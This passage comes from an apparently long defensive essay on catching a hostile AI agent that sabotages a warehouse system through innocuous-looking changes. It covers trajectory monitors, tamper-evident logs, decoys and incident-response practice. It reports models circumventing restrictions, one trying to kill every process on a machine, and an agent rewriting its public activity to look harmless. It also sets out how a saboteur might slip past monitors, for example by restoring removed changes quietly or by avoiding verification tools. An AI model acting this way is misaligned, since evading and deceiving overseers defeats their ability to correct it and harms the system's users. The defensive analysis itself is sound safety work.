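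The two shares also have to come from comparable runs, because an agent can restore a change only after someone has removed it. Suppose overseers removed a change in every hostile run but in only 1% of honest ones, and in each group half the agents whose change was removed restored it. The shares would be 50% and 0.5%, as in the table, even though hostile and honest agents responded to removals in the same way. The difference would come entirely from the overseers' choice of what to remove. To learn whether restoring a change is itself suspicious, a defender has to compare only runs that include a removal.

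In those runs, the most useful distinction is again whether the assigned task needed the change. Going back to restore a change is more suspicious if no instruction, test or later work depends on that change.

### The order of events

Every action in the warehouse attack has a routine explanation.

| Event in the log | Routine explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent makes B | B looks like ordinary maintenance |
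| An overseer removes B | The overseer was tidying up |
| The agent opens the file that held B | Agents reread files all the time |
| The agent makes a change elsewhere with the same effect as B | The first version had a fault |
| The agent makes C | C looks like ordinary maintenance |

The order of events makes the agent's behavior suspicious. If the agent had made the second change before the overseer removed B, the overseer might just have been deleting a duplicate. If the agent had opened the file after making the second change, what it found there couldn't have prompted that change. A monitor that judges each action separately can't tell these cases apart, because they all contain the same actions.

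Agents often reopen a file because its contents are no longer in their context, so an overseer who removed those contents may have caused a check that later looks suspicious. Reopening the file is more suspicious if the agent's current task doesn't involve the file and the contents are still in its context.

Such a return may also be less common than you would expect from the general figures on checking. In *FeatureArc*, agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. After a failed stage, the median number of tool calls rose by only 4% to 18% for nine agents running in Claude Code, and the share spent on testing stayed about the same. Most routine checking therefore seems to concern the work at hand. But an agent can look at old code and still miss the error in it, so the 94.9% doesn't measure how often agents go back.

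An honest agent that believes its task needs a change will probably restore it every time it disappears, so a second return shouldn't count as another factor of 100. It is stronger evidence if, between the two returns, the overseer has told the agent plainly that the change is unwanted.

### Reviewing whole trajectories

After its long-running model got past restrictions during internal use, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a trajectory as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can review the model's actions and let it continue if the alarm was false.

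A pause is a sensible response to evidence of this strength. When 99 out of 100 alarms concern honest work, ending every flagged run would waste much of that work, whereas a pause requires only a short review by the user. The review depends on the user understanding what the agent was doing. A user who sees only the latest action may approve it for the same reason that a monitor of single actions would. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the actions taken in long sessions.

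To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a few of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The company reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that it judged every missed action low in severity. It observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored limited access to the model.

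This is encouraging, but it is a company's account of its own system, and it omits the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of situations tested. The company also already knew about these situations and had used them to develop its new evaluations, so unfamiliar misconduct would be a harder test. Because replays don't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, some runs may not have tested the monitor at all.

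The severity judgements are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but a reviewer might reasonably rate the attempt as more serious.

A bigger uncertainty for the warehouse is whether the monitor could catch sabotage that breaks no explicit rule. The agents in OpenAI's incidents worked around an explicit barrier, so their actions visibly conflicted with a rule. The warehouse agent may have permission to make A, B and C, and an overseer who removes B while tidying up hasn't forbidden the agent to restore it. A monitor would have to recognise that the three changes together cause a loss, or notice that B was restored without any need for it. The published test doesn't show whether the monitor could do either.

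The false-alarm rate would largely decide whether such a monitor is practical. OpenAI says it made the first version conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often. Suppose a monitor flagged 90% of hostile runs and 1% of honest ones, again with 1 run in 10,000 hostile. Only about 1 alarm in 110 would be real. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% of honest runs would raise that to about 1 in 12, a much larger improvement than catching the remaining 10% of hostile runs could bring.

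### Records the agent cannot alter

To recognise a returning change, a defender needs a record of each removal: what the overseer took out, when, why, and whether anyone told the agent. The record must also show what the agent read and changed afterwards. It should include a description of what the removed change did as well as its text, because the agent may write different code with the same effect. A reviewer or monitor can then look for that effect elsewhere in the system.

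The defender needs to keep this record in a log separate from the agent's context, covering the original actions and every intervention. If an overseer replaces B with a corrected step in the context, the edit hides B's removal from the agent and from any person or monitor that reads only the edited transcript. Automatic summaries could also omit such changes.

The agent must not be able to change that log of removals. If it could, it might delete the entry for B, and the replacement for B would then look like a new change. During AISI's cybersecurity test, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

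One established protection is a *hash chain*, in which each log entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Altering an old entry breaks the links that follow. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, so the defender also has to sign the entries with a secret key or keep copies out of the agent's reach.

Sometimes a trajectory reaches an investigator without any such signatures. In *TrajMark*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to make tampering visible in the sequence of actions itself. They put a trusted program, called a wrapper, around a coding agent to divide the trajectory into segments and insert extra read-only actions, called *seals*, between them.

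Each segment's seal is one of twelve kinds of read-only action. To choose the seal, the wrapper calculates a number from a secret key, a summary of the segment and the previous seal, then takes the remainder after dividing by 12. An investigator with the same key repeats the calculation. If someone has altered the segment, the expected seal will usually differ from the one in the record.

An altered segment still has about a 1 in 12 chance of producing the right seal by accident, so the wrapper adds another seal for each pair of segments. Under idealised assumptions, if one segment is changed, the chance that both seals still match is about 1 in 144. A final seal covers the end of the trajectory. With four segments, this makes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 extra actions.

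Zeng and colleagues tested the scheme with three coding agents and three models. When they inserted, deleted or replaced a single eligible action, the seals revealed the edit in 95.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination. When they tried to locate a random edit, 95.8% of the altered places lay within a region the seals had flagged. The flagged region had a median width of 15 actions, in trajectories that averaged about 41, so an investigator would learn roughly where to look but not which action had changed.

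Heavier tampering was harder to detect in one of the three agents, OpenHands. When half of its actions were randomly deleted, the detection rate fell to between 84.8% and 95.0%, because deletion can remove seals along with the content they protect. The rate stayed at 99.4% or higher for the other two agents.

The seals lengthened trajectories by 22.1% on average in SWE-agent, the agent for which the study calculated this increase. They did not clearly affect the quality of the work. Agents solved 26.9% of tasks with the complete scheme, which also marks who ran the agent, and 26.3% without it. But the extra reads complicate any count of an agent's checks, because the wrapper, not the agent, selected them.

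The scheme's seals cover the order and type of the main actions and the names of the files involved, but not the full commands or the content of an edit. A saboteur could therefore rewrite what B contained without raising an alarm, as long as B remained an edit to the same file at the same point. The scheme also can't recover deleted content, and anyone who obtains the key can forge valid seals. An alarm shows that the record is inconsistent, but the cause may be innocent, such as a failed command.

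An overseer who cuts a step from a sealed trajectory could set off the same alarm as an attacker. The log of interventions is then the only way to tell the two apart. Zeng and colleagues themselves prefer cryptographic audit logs wherever a trusted program can keep them, and a company running its own agents should normally be able to arrange that.

A company could use the same log to replace the assumed 0.5% with a measured figure. It could count how often changes that its developers undo in ordinary work reappear, and separate the cases where the task needed the change from those where it didn't.

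## What a defender's response tells the attacker

An overseer who has removed B must also decide whether to let the agent continue without telling it, tell it that B is gone, or stop it and investigate. These responses give a hostile agent different information and have different downsides for an honest one. The overseer usually has to choose before knowing whether the agent is hostile.

### Three responses to the removal of B

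| Response | What a hostile agent learns | What an honest agent loses | What the defender can still find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove B silently | Nothing until it checks, and then only that B has gone, not why | It may build on a change that is no longer there | Whether the agent comes back for B when nobody has told it anything |
| Remove B and tell the agent | Immediately, that B has gone, plus any reason in the notice | Little beyond the change itself | Whether the agent accepts a plain refusal |
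| Stop the agent and investigate | Nothing it can use, unless someone restarts it | Time, and perhaps unfinished work | What A and B were for, but not what the agent would have done next |

If the defender removes B and says nothing, the removal stays hidden only until the agent opens the file that held B. Silence can also mislead an honest agent, as false success messages did in the AppWorld experiments. But it lets the defender see how the agent behaves when it hasn't been warned, which is useful only if somebody reads the log. If the overseer deleted B while tidying up and then moved on, the agent can remake B with nobody watching.

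If an overseer tells a hostile agent that one of its changes was removed, the agent doesn't need to check for itself, and an honest notice is always accurate. In the simple model of the attack, an overseer who announces every removal and investigates none only delays the loss. But an honest agent can use the same notice to repair the gap, ask why the change was removed, or find another method. A change is also more suspicious if it returns after the agent was told it was unwanted.

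Only stopping the agent prevents its next move. It also gives investigators time to find A, which the other two responses leave in the ordering system. But most of the agents a defender stops would be honest, and their users would have to wait or start again.

What a hostile agent can infer from a silent removal depends on whether the overseer announces routine ones. Suppose that, of the 30% chance of losing a part, 10 percentage points come from suspicion and 20 from routine cleanup. If the overseer never announces removals, an agent that finds B missing can infer a one-in-three chance that somebody suspects it.

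If the overseer announces 95% of the tidying but no removals prompted by suspicion, unannounced tidying accounts for only 1 percentage point, against 10 for suspicion. An agent that knows this practice and finds B missing without a notice can be 91% sure that it is under suspicion. Announcing every removal in the same neutral words would bring that probability back to one in three, but the agent would then learn of every removal.

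### What incident responders advise

Security teams face a similar choice when they find an intruder in a computer network. In September 2020, the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, available from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. They recommend first collecting logs and other evidence, then taking measures that don't alert the intruder, and considering outside help to make sure the intruder is gone.

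The agencies give two reasons for not acting immediately. A hasty repair can destroy evidence, such as the contents of a computer's memory. It can also show the intruder that someone has noticed. The intruder may then hide its tracks or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

Several of the mistakes on the agencies' list involve removing one thing at a time. Defenders may block the internet address an intruder uses to control its software, but a new address is inexpensive, and the defenders can no longer watch the traffic to the old one. They may reset a password, but the intruder probably has others and can create new accounts. The agencies call blocking an address "whack-a-mole" if nobody finds out which program was using it and how that program got there.

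An overseer who deletes B without asking what it was for makes the same mistake. A is still in place, the agent can still make C, and the overseer can no longer see what the agent would have built around B.

The five-country advisory still recommends acting against intruders. The agencies want organisations to patch known flaws in internet-facing equipment at once, and to plan password resets so that they cover every compromised account. If the intruder must not find out, they suggest quietly reducing what the affected accounts can do.

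That last measure would suit the warehouse. The overseer could leave A and B alone and withdraw the agent's permission to change the part of the system where C would go. The loss needs all three parts, so it could not happen while investigators looked for the rest of the plan. The agent would learn of the restriction only when it tried to make C. But this assumes the overseer already knows what C is. An overseer who has found only one odd change might be looking at the last part of the attack.

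The agencies base their list on experience and give no figures for how often early removal backfires. In current US guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*).

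Some organisations divert an intruder into a *sandbox*, an isolated system where they can monitor its activity. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment this way can be dangerous, because the intruder could gain more access or break into other machines in the meantime. They also warn that a superficial search can let an intrusion continue indefinitely on machines that nobody examined. For routine threats, they suggest letting security software act on its own, for instance by quarantining malicious programs.

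In August 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies issued a joint advisory on Chinese state-sponsored intruders in telecommunications and other networks. According to NE Herald, it recommends that defenders understand all of the intruders' means of access before taking any visible action, to improve the chance of removing them completely.

An official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told MeriTalk that organisations had struggled for years to choose the right steps for evicting an intruder and put them in the right order. CISA released a planning tool to help. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) describes the tool as matching countermeasures to the techniques that an intruder has used.

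### The State Department in 2014

Few public accounts describe how an intruder responded to each removal. Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017) reports one that Richard Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, gave at a public event. In 2014, intruders and defenders fought over an unclassified computer system at the US State Department. The intruders controlled their software through a command and control channel, a link that carried instructions from outside. Whenever the defenders removed the channel, the intruders set up another, and this went on for about 24 hours.

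Ledgett did not name the attackers or the target, and he placed the fight in 2015. The NSA later corrected the year, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017). The Washington Post identified the attackers as Russian and the target as the State Department.

Intruders had normally fled when discovered, and Ledgett said these were the first to stay and fight. Kevin Mandia, the head of the security company FireEye, told reporters about a similar change at an unnamed US government agency. In about August 2014, Russian hackers there realised that his investigators were watching and carried on anyway. Defenders who expected the hackers to flee would have been wrong. For the same reason, a record of AI agents giving up after a defender removed an earlier step would be weak assurance that the next model will give up too.

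The intruders may have wanted the confrontation. Axios' *Russia hacked State Dept in 2014 to test US response* (2017), summarising the Post's report, describes the attack as a test of how far the United States would escalate. If that is right, each time the defenders removed a channel, the intruders learned something about the US response, which they had come to test, as well as learning that the channel was gone.

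The defenders had two unusual advantages, surprise and a view of the intruders' side, but they still had to remove one channel after another. The NSA could watch the intruders prepare their next moves on the intruders' own networks, and the Post reported that an allied spy agency had broken into the cameras in their workplace. The State Department also shut down its email for a weekend, officially for maintenance. A former official called this a "cover story" to avoid alerting the intruders before the attempt to expel them, according to the Post's text, which a LiveJournal user reposted as *Наблюдение через камеры за людьми, осуществлявшими атаку (APT29)*.

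It is unclear how completely they succeeded. Ledgett said the NSA eventually expelled the intruders. But HSToday's *Months Later, Hackers Still Inside State Department's Network*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, reports that investigators were still finding signs of them three months after the department acknowledged the breach. Whenever investigators blocked one of the hackers' tools, the hackers altered it slightly and tried again. The NSA may have cleared only part of the network, or the intruders may have returned. The public accounts come from American officials and investigators, so the intruders' reasons are largely guesswork.

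### Professional testers and decoys

The Tularosa study provides experimental evidence on whether interference works better when the attacker doesn't expect it. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues report recruiting more than 130 *red teamers*, professionals who break into computer systems to find their weaknesses. Over two days, each red teamer attacked a separate copy of a simulated company network that included 50 real machines.

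On the first day, some of the networks also contained 50 decoys. These responded to scans almost exactly like real machines, but every attack on them failed. The researchers separately varied whether they told testers that the network might involve deception. This produced four groups, including one that was warned but had no decoys. On the second day, nobody received a warning and only the original control group faced decoys, so the researchers could see whether the first day's effects lasted.

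*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) compared the four groups, using data from 123 of the 139 participants. One measure was the use of EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that would work on several of the real machines. The table gives the total number of messages for each group.

| Group | Testers | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, per tester | Messages reporting success | Messages reporting failure |
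|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 235 | 1,121 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 95 | 1,092 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 93 | 3,015 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 0.87 | 107 | 1,098 |

Testers who faced decoys without a warning received nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group, though the differences in message counts were not statistically significant. The researchers think these testers kept repeating attacks that could not work, and often blamed themselves or their tools. 22 of these testers tried to log in to a decoy at least once, compared with 11 of those who had a warning, a statistically significant difference.

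Warned testers touched their first decoy sooner than unwarned testers, after about 12 minutes on average compared with 21, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for fakes. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model, which doubted more of its own genuine text after a warning about insertions.

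Decoys also helped the defender detect attacks. Every tester whose network had decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys impede attackers most when the attackers know deception may be present.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the decoys themselves. The researchers count warned testers' more frequent scans of decoys as wasted effort and their less frequent logins as slower progress, so both increases and decreases in activity count as evidence that the warning works. They also omitted non-significant comparisons between groups for lack of space. The warning had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys, although some testers blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. The testers faced no real consequences and had less time than in their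 usual work.

If the decoy result carries over to agents, removals would still have their effect after a general warning that overseers revise work, and a warning without removals would achieve little. But an attack on a decoy never works, whereas B was in place until somebody removed it. An agent whose context still records B can also compare that record with the file, and the testers had no such record.

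### How an agent differs from an intruder

Human intruders work on their own computers and remember what they did, but an agent's operator controls its context and running time. That control weakens several of the 2020 advisory's reasons for caution.

An operator can stop the agent between two steps and save its entire context, so stopping it destroys much less evidence than switching off a compromised computer might. The agent can't react while stopped, and if the operator resumes it later, it can learn of the pause only from something in its context, such as a timestamp. The State Department's defenders, by contrast, could not freeze their opponents while searching the network.

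The operator can also run copies of the agent from the saved point in a copy of the ordering system, some with B in place and some without. This resembles the sandbox Nelson and colleagues discuss, but avoids much of the danger because the original agent is not running in the meantime. If a hostile agent would restore B half the time, running five independent copies without B would give a 97% chance of seeing at least one restore it. The defender could then hold the inquiry and also answer the question an inquiry normally leaves open.

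Such a test has weaknesses. An honest agent would also restore B if it believed its task needed the change. Outside services are hard to copy convincingly, and an agent that notices the imitation may behave better than it would in the real system. GPT-6 Astra usually noticed the imitation in AISI's simulations.

The advice against piecemeal removal still applies to anything the agent has stored outside its context. A hostile agent may have left notes, a scheduled program or an account that another agent can use, as later agents did in AISI's cybersecurity test. Deleting B and ending the session would leave these in place, so investigators should look for them before anyone restarts work on the system.

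Control over the agent may also be divided. The person who removes B could be a warehouse employee who can edit files but can't see the agent's context or pause it. The company that operates the model can do both, but may never hear about B. For that employee, the agent is much more like an outside intruder, and silently deleting B is the response most likely to leave everyone else uninformed as well.

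A human intruder can use what they learned in one break-in against the next target, but a model normally can't. However, a developer might later train a model on transcripts of such sessions or on public descriptions of how overseers respond, and the new model could then predict a defender's behaviour from the start. A defence that depends on agents never learning about it is therefore unlikely to last.

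### Should agents be able to verify their own history?

A company could give its agents a tool that compares their context with an independent log and reports any differences. This would make the check in the attack quick and reliable, but there are good reasons to want such a tool.

Honest agents could repair damage they would otherwise miss, just as a truthful note about an earlier error helped the models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested. An agent that knows B is gone can also tell its user, who may be the only person who can say whether removing it was a mistake.

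An outsider who gained access to an agent's stored history could edit it, as the overseer can, and insert a step in which the agent appears to have received permission for something dangerous. Models can't reliably recognise such insertions on their own, so an agent would need outside confirmation to reject them.

Covert editing could also damage trust. An agent that knows its overseers secretly rewrite its record has reason to doubt all of it, including genuine instructions and corrections, and so do people who rely on the transcript. This argument is plausible, but the experiments on edited histories didn't measure whether models become less cooperative after discovering an edit.

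The main argument against the tool is that it would tell a hostile agent which of its steps had survived. An organisation would not normally give a suspect that information. Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting the confidentiality of incident records as well as their integrity, and allowing only authorised staff to see them. A log of what was removed from an agent's work could include the reasons for suspecting the agent, so giving it full access would conflict with that advice.

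As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 of a million runs are hostile and that overseers remove a change in 1% of the honest ones. If accurate information raises task completion in those honest runs from 28% to 45%, the difference found in the AppWorld experiments, users gain about 1,700 finished tasks. Suppose also that hostile agents have no other way to check, that each attack has three parts with a 30% chance of losing each, and that there are no inquiries. The tool would then raise the attack's success rate from 34% to 100%, which means 66 more successful attacks. It would be worthwhile only if the harm from each of these were less than the value of about 26 finished tasks, and a sabotaged ordering system would probably do much more harm than that.

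If the defender investigated half of removals, the tool would cause only 22 more losses, and the break-even point would rise to about 77 tasks. A defender who investigates removals can therefore be more open about them.

But if the agent can open the file that held B, as most agents that work on files can, the tool gives a hostile agent little information it couldn't get anyway. Withholding the tool then mainly hurts honest agents that would not have thought to look. Secrecy is most useful when an agent can write to a system but not read from it, or when the overseer can edit the agent's context as well as the files. The dispute is therefore more about whether the defender can keep the removal secret than about the agent's right to its history.

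A verification tool could also help the defender, because the company can record every request. An agent that asks about B when its task doesn't involve B would look suspicious. A careful saboteur would therefore avoid the tool and read the file during other work.

### Partial disclosure

An operator could begin every task with a general notice that people and automatic systems may change or remove any of the agent's work. This is a middle option between full access to the log and complete silence. An honest agent would then know not to rely on an old success message. A hostile agent would learn that checking is worthwhile, though not that B has gone. The notice may reveal little that is new, since the makers of coding agents already describe their rewind functions in public documentation. The drawback is that agents would do extra checking and perhaps doubt records that nobody has touched.

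A defender could also prove who wrote a record without announcing each removal. A trusted program could add a *cryptographic signature* to every entry. Only the holder of a secret key can produce this value, and it no longer matches if someone alters the entry. How much this reveals to the agent depends on whose signatures it can recognise.

If the agent's steps and the overseer's corrections carry different signatures, the agent can see at once that the overseer replaced B. A deletion leaves no entry to inspect, so it would go unnoticed unless the entries are numbered or linked in a hash chain, which would show that something is missing but not what it was.

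The operator could instead use the same signature for every entry written by the agent or an authorised overseer. A valid signature would then show that no outsider wrote the entry, but not whether the agent or an overseer did. The operator would have to tell the agent this, so that it does not take a valid signature as proof that it wrote the entry itself. Together with the general notice, the shared signature would protect honest agents against forged records while keeping individual corrections private.

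Even this arrangement gives a hostile agent some information. If B is missing from the files and every entry in the record is valid, the agent has less reason to blame an outsider and more reason to suspect an overseer, a colleague or an automatic update. The signatures also protect only the record, so an agent that can read the ordering system can still see its state.

The operator could also send the notice to the user instead of the agent. The user could then ask the agent to repair B if it was an honest change, or tell the operator that nobody had requested it. Until the user replied, an honest agent might keep working as if B were still in place, so this suits changes that other work doesn't depend on. A hostile agent wouldn't see the notice, but it would learn of the removal as soon as the user asked about B, and the wording of the question could reveal whether anyone was suspicious.
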